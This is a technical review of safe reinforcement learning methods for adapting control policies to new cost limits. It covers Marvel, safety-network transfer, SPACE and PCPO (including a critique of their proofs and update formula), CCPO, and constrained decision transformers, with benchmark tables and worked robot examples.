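| Task | Old policy | From scratch | Warm start | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
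| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1,074.3 / 28.8 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 1,544.8 / 20.0 |

The warm start sometimes did better than training from scratch. In CarRun, where the old policy's cost was 72, it brought the cost below the limit and earned more reward. In HalfCheetah, it met the limit, while training from scratch did not. In BallRun and CarCircle, it started below the limit and ended above it, the opposite of its failure in BallCircle. Even in BallCircle, a warm start from a policy that Chen and colleagues had trained with another offline algorithm ended with a cost of 100. The outcome of plain retraining therefore depends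 heavily on how the old policy was trained.

### Wrong estimates and the wrong multiplier

Chen and colleagues attribute the excessive caution partly to the value estimates. An offline learner can't test actions that are missing from its data, so the algorithm deliberately overestimates their cost. Its estimates for familiar actions are very low because most of the recorded actions incurred no cost. The policy therefore keeps to familiar actions even though the limit would allow a higher cost.

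To check the estimates, they ranked situations and actions by predicted value and compared the ranking with the outcomes in simulation. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the order is reversed. For BallCircle examples from the dataset, the correlation was −0.39 for reward and 0.17 for cost. The learner was therefore using reward estimates that tended to favor worse actions, which may explain why its reward fell at first.

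The other cause is the multiplier, λ. One offline algorithm produced a λ of about 1,500 in BallCircle, but the online learner needed about 0.65. The two causes can reinforce each other. According to *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), λ usually starts small, and inaccurate cost estimates can make it fluctuate or drift.

Marvel deals with the estimates first, in a step called value pre-alignment. It leaves the old policy unchanged and uses the old data to estimate again what that policy would earn and incur. For each recorded action a in state s, with reward r and next state s′, it moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward

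r + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − β log π_B(a′ | s′)],

where the old policy π_B chooses a′. A second network does the same for cost. This formula leaves out the penalty on unfamiliar actions. The β term raises the estimates where the old policy is unsure what to do, which for reward encourages exploration.

Chen and colleagues prove that each round of re-estimation shrinks the inherited error by a factor of γ, until it reaches a minimum that depends on the quality of the data and the network. In BallCircle, the correlations for reward and cost both rose to about 0.83 for examples from the dataset, but for randomly chosen starting points they rose only to 0.57 for reward and 0.36 for cost. In CarRun, the reward correlation for random starting points was still about zero afterward, so the method can't always make up for missing data.

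Re-estimation makes the policy bolder and can therefore cause violations, so Marvel also adjusts λ more quickly. It uses a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool for keeping a machine near a target:

λ = max(0, K_P e + I + K_D d).

Here e is a smoothed average of recent overshoots, I accumulates the overshoots over time, and d is the recent rise in cost. The I term serves the same function as the ordinary multiplier update. The K_P term responds to an overshoot immediately, and the K_D term can respond to rising cost before the policy reaches the limit. Marvel's adaptive version increases K_P and K_I, the rate at which I accumulates, when the average cost is above the limit and reduces them when it is below. It increases K_D when the cost fluctuates.

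After 100 updates in BallCircle, Marvel earned a reward of 580, more than ten times that of the warm start, at a cost of 19.2. After 100 updates in CarRun, it earned a reward of 538 at a cost of 17.0, keeping almost all of the old policy's reward while removing a large constraint violation. Marvel can still cause a brief spike in cost at the start of online training.

With the adaptive controller but no re-estimation, learning was about as poor as with the plain warm start. Re-estimation with the ordinary multiplier update took much longer to bring costs down. Chen and colleagues also tried a well-chosen initial λ without re-estimation, which helped but still performed much worse than Marvel. These tests matter because the paper is inconsistent about whether the warm start used the adaptive controller. The main text says every baseline did, but an appendix says the warm start did not.

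Further tests in BallCircle separated the parts of re-estimation:

| What Marvel re-estimated | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost, with the β term | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| Reward and cost, without the β term | 511.3 | 16.9 |
| Reward only | 364.7 | 11.2 |
| Cost only | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Reward and cost, starting from new value networks | 1.2 | 51.0 |

The last row shows that the old value networks were worth keeping even though their rankings were poor. The quality of the old policy mattered less. When Chen and colleagues started with a policy that earned 446 instead of 166, the final reward was about 605, almost the same as before, and the cost was 20.9, slightly over the limit.

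How much these remedies would help depends on whether the limit or the cost function has changed. If the old policy learned online and only the limit is new, its value estimates contain no offline pessimism and still describe its reward and cost. The multiplier λ may be wrong, though, so adjusting it faster could still help. If the cost function is new, the old cost estimates no longer apply. Value pre-alignment could replace them only if engineers had kept the old data and could calculate the new cost of every recorded step. Chen and colleagues did not test either case.

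### Transferring what the agent knows about danger

Mani and colleagues tested transfer between tasks with different sources of cost. They trained a separate network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. It outputs a probability for each range of steps, and the policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observations. The network learns from the agent's recent experience under several versions of the policy, so its predictions don't reflect only the latest version.

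The original task, PointButton1, required a simulated robot to press the correct buttons while avoiding wrong buttons, fixed hazards and moving obstacles. The new task, PointGoal1, required it to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. The cost limit was 10 in both. The two tasks normally give the robot observations of different sizes, so Mani and colleagues first converted the observations to a common format.

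They first transferred only the safety network and trained a new policy with CPO. With the safety network frozen, the agent learned faster and met the limit sooner than with plain CPO. Its final reward was lower than that of an agent whose safety network was trained from scratch on the new task, because the unsafe states were distributed differently. When they fine-tuned the transferred network, the agent reached about the same final performance as one with a newly trained safety network and met the limit sooner.

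Part of the gain over plain CPO comes from having a safety network. In PointGoal1, adding one without transfer raised the final reward from 6.25 to 11.63 and slightly reduced the cost rate during training. Comparing the fine-tuned network with the newly trained one shows the benefit of transfer more clearly. Transfer led to earlier compliance but not a higher final reward.

Mani and colleagues then transferred the policy as well. Even without a safety network, the old policy learned the new task faster than a new policy did, which is direct evidence for retraining. Adding the frozen safety network sped up learning further, and fine-tuning that network improved both learning speed and compliance with the limit.

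The frozen safety network was also useful when the limit changed. Mani and colleagues transferred the network and the policy from PointButton1, where the cost limit was 10, to versions of PointGoal1 with other limits. The agent learned faster than one that received only the old policy, and it still met the new limits. The network predicts how close the agent is to incurring a cost, and that prediction doesn't depend on how much cost the limit allows.

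## Using the old policy as a guide at an adjustable distance

Yang and colleagues train a new network and keep the old policy as a reference throughout, rather than using it only as a starting point. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration (SPACE), caps the distance between the new policy and the old one and raises the cap as training goes on.

Using the old policy as a guide requires less access to it than using it as a starting point for training. To retrain the old network, engineers need its parameters and have to keep its architecture. SPACE needs only the old policy's action probabilities in the states that the learner visits. Yang and colleagues used Gaussian policies, which give every action a nonzero probability density and so keep the KL divergence finite. They left rule-based old policies to future work.

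### The case against an imitation weight

The usual way to learn from a guide is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight w times the divergence from the old policy. Suppose the warehouse robot's old policy goes fast one time in three, and a new cost limit of 3 would allow it to go fast two times in three. With w = 12, reward minus penalty is highest when the robot goes fast about 45% of the time, so it earns about 6.7 instead of the 8 it could earn under the new limit, however long it trains. With w = 4, the penalty is weak enough that the robot learns to go fast two times in three. The highest weight that allows this is about 4.3, but engineers can't calculate it without already knowing the best policy.

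A fixed weight causes a different problem when the old policy violates the new constraint, because the imitation penalty keeps pulling the learner toward the violation while the cost limit pushes it away. Yang and colleagues also object that adding such a penalty does not ensure that the learner satisfies the constraint in every episode.

Some methods gradually reduce the weight, which eventually removes the pull toward the old policy. But the schedule depends on the number of updates rather than on the learner's progress, so the learner can lose its guide while it still needs one. Yang and colleagues wanted the old policy to be able to influence learning at any stage.

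The SPACE paper compares SPACE with methods whose weight w is meant to fade. These methods replace w with w^β after each update, where β is between 0 and 1. This formula leaves a weight of 1 unchanged and moves any other positive weight toward 1 instead of 0. Since the paper sets the weight to 1 in all experiments, either the code used a different formula or the weights never faded.

Unlike a penalty, a cap on distance has no effect until the learner reaches it. In the robot example, any cap of at least 0.231 lets the learner choose p = 2/3. Someone still has to choose the cap. SPACE starts with a small one and widens it when training goes badly.

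### PCPO: improve the reward, then correct the cost

SPACE builds on *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), a method for learning without a guide. Each PCPO update first takes the best step for reward inside a trust region, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit, PCPO projects it onto the constraint by moving to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit.

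The formulas below follow SPACE's notation, which differs from the notation used above for CPO. Here c is the gradient of cost, d = J_C − h_C is the overshoot, and F is the matrix that approximates the KL divergence. The gradient of reward is still g, and δ is still the size of the trust region. One PCPO update changes the network's parameters θ to

θ + uF⁻¹g − max(0, (u cᵀF⁻¹g + d)/(cᵀL⁻¹c)) L⁻¹c, where u = √(2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)).

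The term uF⁻¹g is the reward step. The fraction's numerator is the predicted overshoot after that step, and the last term removes that overshoot. If the predicted overshoot is negative, the maximum is zero and the reward step is unchanged.

The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. With L = F, the projection changes the policy's behaviour as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. With L equal to the identity matrix, it changes the parameters as little as possible, measured by straight-line distance (the 2-norm).

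PCPO can recover from a violation quickly because the trust region limits only the reward step. For the robot with p = 2/3, a new limit of 2 and δ = 0.01, the reward step raises p to 0.733 and the projection lowers it to 1/3, so the robot complies after one update. CPO needed about five updates. The divergence between the robot's policies before and after the PCPO update is 0.231, or 23 times the cap on the reward step.

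The large jump is accurate here because the robot's cost is linear in p. For a neural network, the projection relies on a local estimate that may be wrong at that distance. The worst-case bounds in the PCPO paper reflect this. The bound on overshoot is the same as CPO's if the starting policy is feasible, but if it is infeasible, δ in the bound becomes δ + d²/(2cᵀF⁻¹c). For the robot, the added term is 0.25, which would raise the worst-case overshoot from about 1,400ε to about 7,100ε if the robot repeated its choice with γ = 0.99. The proof also assumes that the starting overshoot is small, which may not be true of an old policy under a much tighter limit.

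When the starting policy is feasible, CPO instead has the advantage, because its predicted reward is at least as high as PCPO's. PCPO's projected update (with L = F) then stays inside the trust region and meets the predicted cost limit, and CPO chooses the update with the highest predicted reward among all those that satisfy both conditions. Belouadah and colleagues describe PCPO's trade-off as a simpler update that enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

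Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with earlier methods on simulated robots and traffic control. None of the methods had an old policy to learn from. On average, PCPO earned about 15% more reward than the earlier methods, with 3.5 times less constraint violation, and it was the only method that learned to satisfy the constraints in every task.

The choice of L also affects where learning stops. At the best policy on the constraint boundary, g must be a multiple of c, since otherwise some small change would raise reward without changing cost. PCPO stops only where g is a multiple of c if L = F. If it uses the 2-norm, it instead stops where F⁻¹g is a multiple of c.

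For example, let F be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, and let c = (1, 1) and g = (1, 4). Then F⁻¹g = (1, 1) = c, so the 2-norm version stops, even though a small move in the direction (−1, 1) would raise reward without changing cost. In the PCPO experiments, the 2-norm version still satisfied constraints better, though its reward tended to fluctuate more. Yang and colleagues later chose between the two versions of SPACE by testing them, and used the 2-norm for traffic tasks.

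### SPACE's three steps

SPACE adds a projection toward the old policy between PCPO's two steps. Let J_D(π) be the expected total divergence of a policy π from the old policy π_B. Each update then has three steps:

1. The reward step moves the policy in the direction that most improves reward, within a trust region of size δ.
2. The old-policy projection moves the result to the nearest policy for which the predicted J_D is at most h_D, the radius of the region around the old policy.
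3. The cost projection moves that result to the nearest policy for which the predicted J_C is at most h_C.

The cost projection comes last, so the cost limit takes priority if an update can't satisfy both limits. If a new network starts far from the old policy, the old-policy projection transfers much of the skill in early updates. Once the learner is well inside the region, that projection has no effect.

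Solving the three steps exactly would be impractical for a neural network. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate reward, cost and J_D by straight lines near the current parameters, and approximate the trust region with F. This gives a single formula, equation 10 in their paper:

θ_new = θ + uF⁻¹g − μ_D L⁻¹a − μ_C L⁻¹c,

μ_D = max(0, (u aᵀF⁻¹g + b)/(aᵀL⁻¹a)),

μ_C = max(0, (u cᵀF⁻¹g + d)/(cᵀL⁻¹c)).

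| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ, θ_new | The network's parameters before and after the update |
| g | Gradient of expected reward with respect to the parameters |
| a | Gradient of the divergence from the old policy |
| c | Gradient of expected cost |
| b | J_D − h_D, the distance by which the current policy is outside the region (negative if it is inside) |
| d | J_C − h_C, the current overshoot of the cost limit (negative if the policy complies) |
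| F | Matrix that approximates the KL divergence for small parameter changes |
| L | F for the KL projection, or the identity matrix for the 2-norm projection |
| δ | Size of the trust region for the reward step |
| u | √(2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)), which scales the reward step to fit the trust region |
| μ_D, μ_C | Sizes of the corrections for distance and cost |

The names μ_D and μ_C are shorthand for the two corrections, which the paper writes out in full. Each works like a Lagrange multiplier that SPACE recalculates at every update. In effect, μ_D is an imitation weight that is large when the learner is far outside the region and zero when the reward step leaves the learner inside it. If μ_D is always zero, the formula is PCPO's.

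As in PCPO, δ limits only the reward step. Yang and colleagues argue that δ is small enough that they can estimate both projections from the current policy's data, but a projection can be large even when δ is small. They suggest that inaccurate projections may be one reason why reward varied more between runs in a car-racing game when the initial radius was very small.

### When the radius grows

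The initial radius was between 3 and 10 in the main experiments. SPACE widens it whenever the current policy has a higher cost or a lower reward than the previous one. A higher cost may mean that the region around the old policy contains no feasible policy. A lower reward may mean that the old policy is holding the learner back. In either case, the new radius is

h_D + 10·(J_C − h_C)².

With a limit of 5 and a cost of 6, the rule adds 10 to the radius, which would triple an initial radius of 5. The paper reports that the choice of the constant 10 has little effect on performance.

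The rule never reduces the radius, so a few noisy estimates can permanently weaken the guide. It also compares each policy with the previous one instead of with the limit. If cost rises from 1 to 2 under a limit of 5, the policy is still safe, but the rule adds 90 to the radius. A policy that stays above the limit at a constant cost and reward doesn't trigger any widening, although noise in the estimates probably would eventually.

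Squaring the difference between the learner's cost and the limit treats a cost below the limit like one above it. This helps a learner with an overly cautious guide, because the region grows quickly while the learner's cost is well below the limit. But the region does not grow when the learner's cost equals the limit, even if its reward is poor. This could be a problem when the old policy is close to the limit but performs badly.

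*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from a different research group, responds to danger in the opposite way to SPACE. It trains a guide, called SaGui, in a controlled setting to explore safely without knowing the reward of the final task. A student policy then learns that task. The method keeps the student close to the guide while the student is unreliable, and removes the guide's influence as training progresses. The guide can also act in the student's place, whereas SPACE always collects data with the policy it is training.

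SaGui keeps an unsafe student closer to its guide, while SPACE lets the student move farther away when cost rises. The difference comes from what each method assumes about the guide. SaGui requires the guide's cost limit to be no higher than the new one and assumes that the features relevant to safety carry over to the new task. Under these assumptions, a guide that was safe in the original task is provably safe in the new one. SPACE allows for the possibility that the guide causes the violation, in which case staying close to it would make the violation worse.

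SPACE applies the same rule whether or not the old policy is safe. If a learner guided by a safe bus driver starts to drive dangerously, SPACE lets it move further from the bus driver's behavior, although moving closer would reduce the danger. Engineers could avoid this by measuring how well the old policy satisfies the new constraint before deciding how to adjust the allowed distance.

### Whether the wider region contains a feasible policy

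Lemma 4.1 in the SPACE paper is meant to justify the widening rule, but its proof doesn't establish the result. According to the lemma, if the radius grows by at least a term of order (J_C − h_C)², the region will contain a feasible policy and reach the boundary of the feasible set, where cost equals the limit.

Let π* be a policy on that boundary and π_k the learner's current policy. Using the performance bound of Achiam and colleagues, the proof derives

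D(π*‖π_k) ≥ (1 − γ)⁴ (J_C(π_k) − h_C)² / (2γ²ε²),

where D is the average KL divergence over the states that π_k visits. This is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. A region that reaches the boundary must therefore have at least a certain radius, but a region with that radius may still fall short. If a town is at least three miles away, a three-mile walk won't necessarily get you there. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a guarantee would need an upper bound on the distance to some feasible policy.

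The robot's repeated delivery problem shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose the new limit is 200 and the learner's current policy is the old one, whose total cost is 300. With ε = 1, the lower bound is about 0.00005, while the actual distance to the boundary is 0.231, about 4,500 times as large. A region with the lower bound as its radius would let p fall by less than half a percentage point, so it would contain no feasible policy.

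Even the lower bound isn't reliable, because its derivation drops the cost-advantage term discussed earlier. Another problem arises when the proof converts the distance from the current policy into the distance from the old policy. It uses the identity

D(π*‖π_B) = D(π*‖π_k) + D(π_k‖π_B) + X,

where X is the average over states of the sum, over actions, of (log π_k − log π_B)(π* − π_k). X can be positive or negative, depending on whether the boundary lies away from the old policy or toward it.

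For the one-step robot, let the old policy have p = 2/3, the current policy p = 1/2 and the boundary policy p = 1/3. The three terms on the right are then 0.057, 0.059 and 0.116, which add up to 0.231 after rounding. X is half of the total. The proof treats X as part of a term proportional to the squared overshoot, but X is roughly proportional to the overshoot itself. Halving a small overshoot cuts the squared term to a quarter but only roughly halves X, so the squared term can't account for X when the overshoot is small.

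The notation adds to the difficulty. The lemma requires the radius to grow by at least "O((J_C − h_C)²)", but O(x) normally means at most some multiple of x. That includes zero, so read literally, the condition doesn't require the radius to grow at all.

The constant of 10 used in practice makes up for much of this. The constant in the proof is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, so the practical rule widens the region about two billion times as fast. In the repeated robot problem, applying the rule once would add 100,000 to the radius, although 23.1 would be enough. The region would then certainly contain a feasible policy, but it would be so large that the old policy would no longer have any influence, and SPACE would continue as PCPO.

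Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the region may never grow enough to include the best policy. They suggest running SPACE several times, using each learned policy as the old policy in the next run.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Theorem 5.1 guarantees that SPACE reaches an ε-first-order stationary point within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². Here ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the ε in the performance bound, and making it ten times smaller can require a hundred times as many updates. At such a point, the policy satisfies the cost constraint and lies within the region around the old policy, and no move to another allowed policy would raise the predicted reward by more than ε. The prediction uses only the local slope of the reward, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

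The theorem assumes that both sets of allowed parameters are fixed, bounded, convex and overlapping. In SPACE, the region around the old policy grows during training, and a neural network's feasible parameters need not form a convex set. Lemma 4.1 was supposed to guarantee the overlap. Yang and colleagues also assume that neither set has a diameter greater than H, which they agree is too strong in practice.

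They interpret the theorem as support for a small initial radius, because the guaranteed improvement per update is larger when H is small. However, H has to cover both sets, so shrinking the region around the old policy doesn't reduce H if the cost-feasible set is the larger of the two.

For the 2-norm projection, the paper uses a modified definition of a stationary point that includes F. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out the learner stopping when it could still raise reward without raising the cost, as in the earlier example.

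According to the theorem, reward also rises at every update until the learner reaches a stationary point. This can't be true for a learner that starts out violating the constraint and earning more reward than any feasible policy can. For example, the robot with p = 2/3 has to give up at least 2 of its reward to comply with a limit of 2.

The proof requires a step size for which the gain from the reward step outweighs any loss from the final projection. No such step size exists for the robot, because the cost projection cancels the whole gain and removes another 2. The theorem therefore fails in one of the main cases SPACE is meant to handle, where a policy earns a high reward by breaking the new constraint.

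Finally, the theorem covers a different sequence of steps from the one in equation 10. If the current policy is inside the region around the old policy, the analysed version projects onto that region and then onto the cost constraint, which matches SPACE's description. If the current policy satisfies the cost constraint, the order is reversed, and the final projection onto the region around the old policy may take the policy back over the cost limit. In both cases, the second projection starts from the result of the first, unlike in equation 10.

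### A missing link between the two projections

Yang and colleagues derive equation 10 in Appendix C of the SPACE paper. To limit computation, they start the cost projection from the policy produced by the reward step instead of the one produced by the old-policy projection. The formula then adds both corrections to the reward step. The cost correction therefore ignores any change in cost caused by moving toward the old policy.

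For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, and F and L are both the identity matrix, so both projections use straight-line distance. The current parameters are (0, 0), and the reward step moves them to (1, 1). The cost gradient is c = (1, 0) with d = 0, so the current policy is exactly at the cost limit, and any increase in the first parameter would exceed it. The divergence gradient is a = (−0.6, 0.8) with b = 0.3, so the current policy is slightly outside the region around the old policy.

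After the reward step, the predicted distance outside the region is −0.6 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. Since a has length 1, μ_D is 0.5, and the old-policy projection subtracts 0.5a = (−0.3, 0.4). This moves the parameters from (1, 1) to (1.3, 0.6) and raises the predicted overshoot from 1 to 1.3. The cost correction in Equation 10 is based on (1, 1), so it removes only 1 of that 1.3.

| Point | Parameters | Predicted cost above the limit |
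|---|---|---|
| After the reward step | (1, 1) | 1 |
| After the old-policy projection | (1.3, 0.6) | 1.3 |
| Final result from equation 10 | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| Final result if the cost projection starts from (1.3, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | 0 |

The published formula violates even the linear approximation of the cost constraint it is meant to satisfy. Some points in this example satisfy both constraints, so the violation is not caused by a region that is too small. Both final results lie outside the region around the old policy, because a single pass of projections guarantees only the last constraint. The PCPO paper recommends alternating between projections to find a point that satisfies several constraints.

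Whenever the reward step reaches or exceeds the cost limit, equation 10 leaves a predicted overshoot of −μ_D cᵀL⁻¹a. The overshoot is positive if moving toward the old policy raises cost, as it would when a learner follows the racing driver. If doing so lowers cost, as with the bus driver, the formula counts some of the reduction twice and makes the policy too cautious. For example, changing a to (0.6, 0.8) and b to −0.9 gives a final result of (−0.3, 0.6), which is 0.3 below the limit. Projecting in sequence would again give (0, 0.6), exactly at the limit.

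This result follows from the published formulas, and Yang and colleagues don't report it as a failure in their experiments. Later updates may also correct the overshoot, because they measure the new cost and include it in d. The warehouse robot shows how this can happen. Let the old policy have p = 2/3, the new learner start at p = 1/2, the cost limit be 2, δ be 0.01 and the initial radius be 0.03. Applying equation 10 and the widening rule gives the following sequence:

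| Policy | p | Cost | Radius used for the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.50 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 2.24 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.364 | 2.09 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The first update brings the robot down to the limit, but the second pulls it toward its old policy and breaks the limit again. The fall in reward between policies 0 and 1 triggers the widening rule, but the region doesn't widen because policy 1 is exactly at the limit. The higher cost of policy 2 then widens the region enough to include a feasible policy. After that, the old-policy projection has no effect and the robot stays at p = 1/3. With a fixed radius of 0.03, the robot would settle at a cost of about 2.15, above the limit.

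If the cost projection started from the result of the old-policy projection, the robot would stay at p = 1/3 from the first update onward. This would change equation 10 only by subtracting μ_D cᵀL⁻¹a from the numerator of μ_C. SPACE already calculates L⁻¹a for the old-policy projection, so the correction would require only one more dot product.

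## Training one policy for many constraints in advance

Retraining and SPACE both begin after a mismatch has appeared. If engineers expect the limit to vary, they can instead train one policy that takes the limit as an input and set that input for each deployment. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that could work to one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. The same could apply to a robot sold to customers with different safety rules. A separate policy for each limit requires a lot of training, and using the strictest limit everywhere gives up reward where the rules are looser.

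For the two-action warehouse robot, such a policy is a simple formula. With a near-miss limit h between 1 and 4, the best probability of going fast is (h − 1)/3. In larger problems nobody knows the formula, so a network has to learn it by training at a few limits.

An alternative that takes less training is to keep a few fixed-limit policies and choose randomly between two of them at the start of each run, with weights set to meet the new limit. Suppose the three-action robot has one policy for a limit of 1 and another for a limit of 4. Under a limit of 2, it can use the first with probability 2/3. Its average cost is then exactly 2, but its average reward is 6, compared with 8 for the best policy under that limit. Training another policy at a limit of 2 would remove this loss. Random choice can't bring the average cost below that of the most cautious policy, and about one run in three still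 uses the policy with an average cost of 4.

### Conditioning on the limit

Yao and colleagues' method, constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO), collects experience in the environment under a few training limits, then uses it to train the policy for other limits too.

It first learns to estimate future reward and cost under any limit h. Each estimate has the form

Q(s, a | h) = ψ(s, a)ᵀ z(h),

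where ψ is a list of features of the situation and action, and z is a list of weights that depends only on the limit. Reward and cost each have their own ψ and z. Experience gathered under a limit of 20 therefore improves the features that the estimate for a limit of 50 also uses.

The next step calculates a target policy for each limit the designer wants to cover:

q(a | s, h) ∝ π(a | s, h) exp((Q_R(s, a | h) − λ Q_C(s, a | h))/η).

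Here π is the current policy, λ is the weight on cost, and η controls how far the target moves from π. For each h, a small convex optimization finds λ and η, without new experience, so that the target stays inside a trust region and meets the limit according to the estimates. For example, if the two-action robot currently has p = 2/3 and η is 1, λ = 2.23 gives a target of p = 1/2, which meets a limit of 2.5. Raising λ to 2.46 gives p = 1/3, which meets a limit of 2.

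Finally, supervised learning trains one network to reproduce the targets for many limits at once, with a cap on how much each update can change it. CCPO repeats these steps, and at deployment the user only has to enter h. Because each limit gets its own λ, the method does not rely on a multiplier left over from a different limit. It needs more computation than an ordinary Lagrangian method.

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the value estimates, and the same expression bounds the overshoot:

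error ≤ z₀ B σ K √M / N^β.

N is the number of training limits, M is the number of features, and K is the largest possible size of a feature. The factor z₀ sets the confidence level. The bound assumes that the true values split into ψ and z as above, and that each weight in z is a polynomial in the limit plus random noise of size σ. B and β depend on the polynomial's degree. The training limits must divide the target range evenly, and the bound covers only limits inside that range.

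The polynomial assumption can fail where the best policy changes in kind. If the three-action robot repeats its choice, its future reward depends on V(h), which has a corner at a limit of 2. A polynomial cannot fit a corner exactly, so the error near the corner is systematic, but the proof treats this error as noise. The bound on overshoot also omits the final network's error in fitting its targets.

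In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues trained at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. The table shows average reward and average overshoot at the limits not used in training. One baseline adds the limit to the observations of a standard constrained learner (SAC). The other two (PPO and TRPO) combine the two nearest fixed-limit policies at every step, whereas the coin toss picks one policy for the whole run.

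| Task | CCPO | Limit as an observation (SAC) | Combined policies (PPO) | Combined policies (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 699 / 0.83 | 767 / 6.29 | 668 / 3.40 | 699 / 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 402 / 1.49 | 331 / 12.74 | 438 / 11.07 | 461 / 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 626 / 0.47 | 699 / 14.97 | 343 / 0.21 | 292 / 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 456 / 0.33 | 355 / 9.96 | 387 / 11.18 | 464 / 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 660 / 3.25 | 626 / 7.76 | 620 / 6.73 | 605 / 0.03 |

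CCPO had the smallest overshoot in three tasks. In Drone-Circle and Ant-Run, one of the combined policies was safer than CCPO but earned less reward. Simply giving a standard learner the limit did not work well, which suggests that the way CCPO uses the limit matters. When Yao and colleagues removed the split into ψ and z, the overshoot at new limits in Drone-Circle rose from 0.47 to 7.74.

These averages combine results for limits within the training range and limits outside it. An overshoot of 3 matters much more under a limit of 10 than under a limit of 70, and 10 is also the limit furthest below the training range.

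### Learning the trade-off from recorded runs

CCPO has to act in the environment while it learns. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead train on recorded runs in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CDT, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from recent states and actions and two targets: the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. To impose a limit of 10, the user sets the initial cost target to 10. After every step, CDT subtracts the reward and cost just received from the targets, so the policy's input includes the cost it can still incur.

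The user may ask for an impossible combination of reward and cost. Suppose the best recorded run with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 70, and the user asks for 80. The network could miss the reward target or break the cost limit, and ordinary imitation doesn't train it to favor missing the target. Liu and colleagues therefore add a copy of that run to the training data, relabeled as the right response to a request for 80 at a cost of 10. This trains the network to prioritize the cost limit over the reward target.

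With a cost limit of 10, CDT's average cost stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks. Without relabelling, it exceeded the limit in all five, averaging about 1.5 times the limit.

Liu and colleagues then kept the reward target fixed and varied the cost target. Within the range of costs in the data, the actual cost followed the target closely and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest cost in the data, the actual cost levelled off. At those higher targets, a simpler imitation learner that also received the cost target had a sharp rise in cost in one task and a large drop in reward in the others.

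Levelling off keeps the policy within the looser limit, but the policy gains nothing from the extra allowance. The result doesn't show what happens under a limit that no recorded run satisfied. The data were also unusually suitable, because Liu and colleagues had generated them with a constrained learner and gradually raised its limit so that the runs covered a wide range of costs.

In February 2026, Bai and colleagues published a successor, the Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT). Their analysis explains why plain conditioning can fail. In an idealized setting, the gap between the requested and actual totals is at most a constant times

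ε(1/α + 2)H²,

where H is the length of a run, ε is the chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the smallest share of recorded runs, from any starting state, that match the requested reward and cost. If one run in ten matches, the factor in brackets is 12, but if only one in a thousand does, it is 1,002. Asking for high reward at low cost is therefore unreliable when few recorded runs achieved it.

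As printed, the cost inequality only limits how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost, but safety requires a limit on how far it can exceed the requested cost. Applying the same argument to the negative of the cost would probably give that upper limit.

RCDT makes three changes to CDT's training. It gives more weight to recorded runs with high reward and low cost, favours actions with high estimated future reward, and adds a penalty that rises when the estimated cost exceeds a reference level. Users can still request any cost limit at deployment. However, the reference level stays fixed during training, so the designer's choice of level may favour some limits over others.

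Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on 34 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded runs in robot control and driving. They trained one policy per task and tested it at three cost limits, either 10, 20 and 40 or 20, 40 and 80. In the table, rewards are scaled using the lowest and highest in the data, and a cost of 1 equals the limit. TraC, a competing method, trains a separate policy for each limit.

| Task group | CDT reward / cost | RCDT reward / cost | TraC reward / cost |
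|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (17 tasks) | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.46 / 0.93 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.56 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.40 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.54 |

RCDT's average cost exceeded the limit in 5 of the 34 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT and 4 for TraC. A single RCDT policy for all three limits complied about as often as separately trained policies and earned more reward. It exceeded the limit most in CarCircle2, where its cost was nearly two and a half times the limit.

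Averaging over limits can hide a violation at one of them, though. A policy with costs of 1.8, 0.7 and 0.4 times the limit at limits of 10, 20 and 40 would average 0.97 and count as safe, despite exceeding the strictest limit by 80%. RCDT's average was 0.99 in three tasks. Results for each limit would be better evidence of whether the policy adapts.

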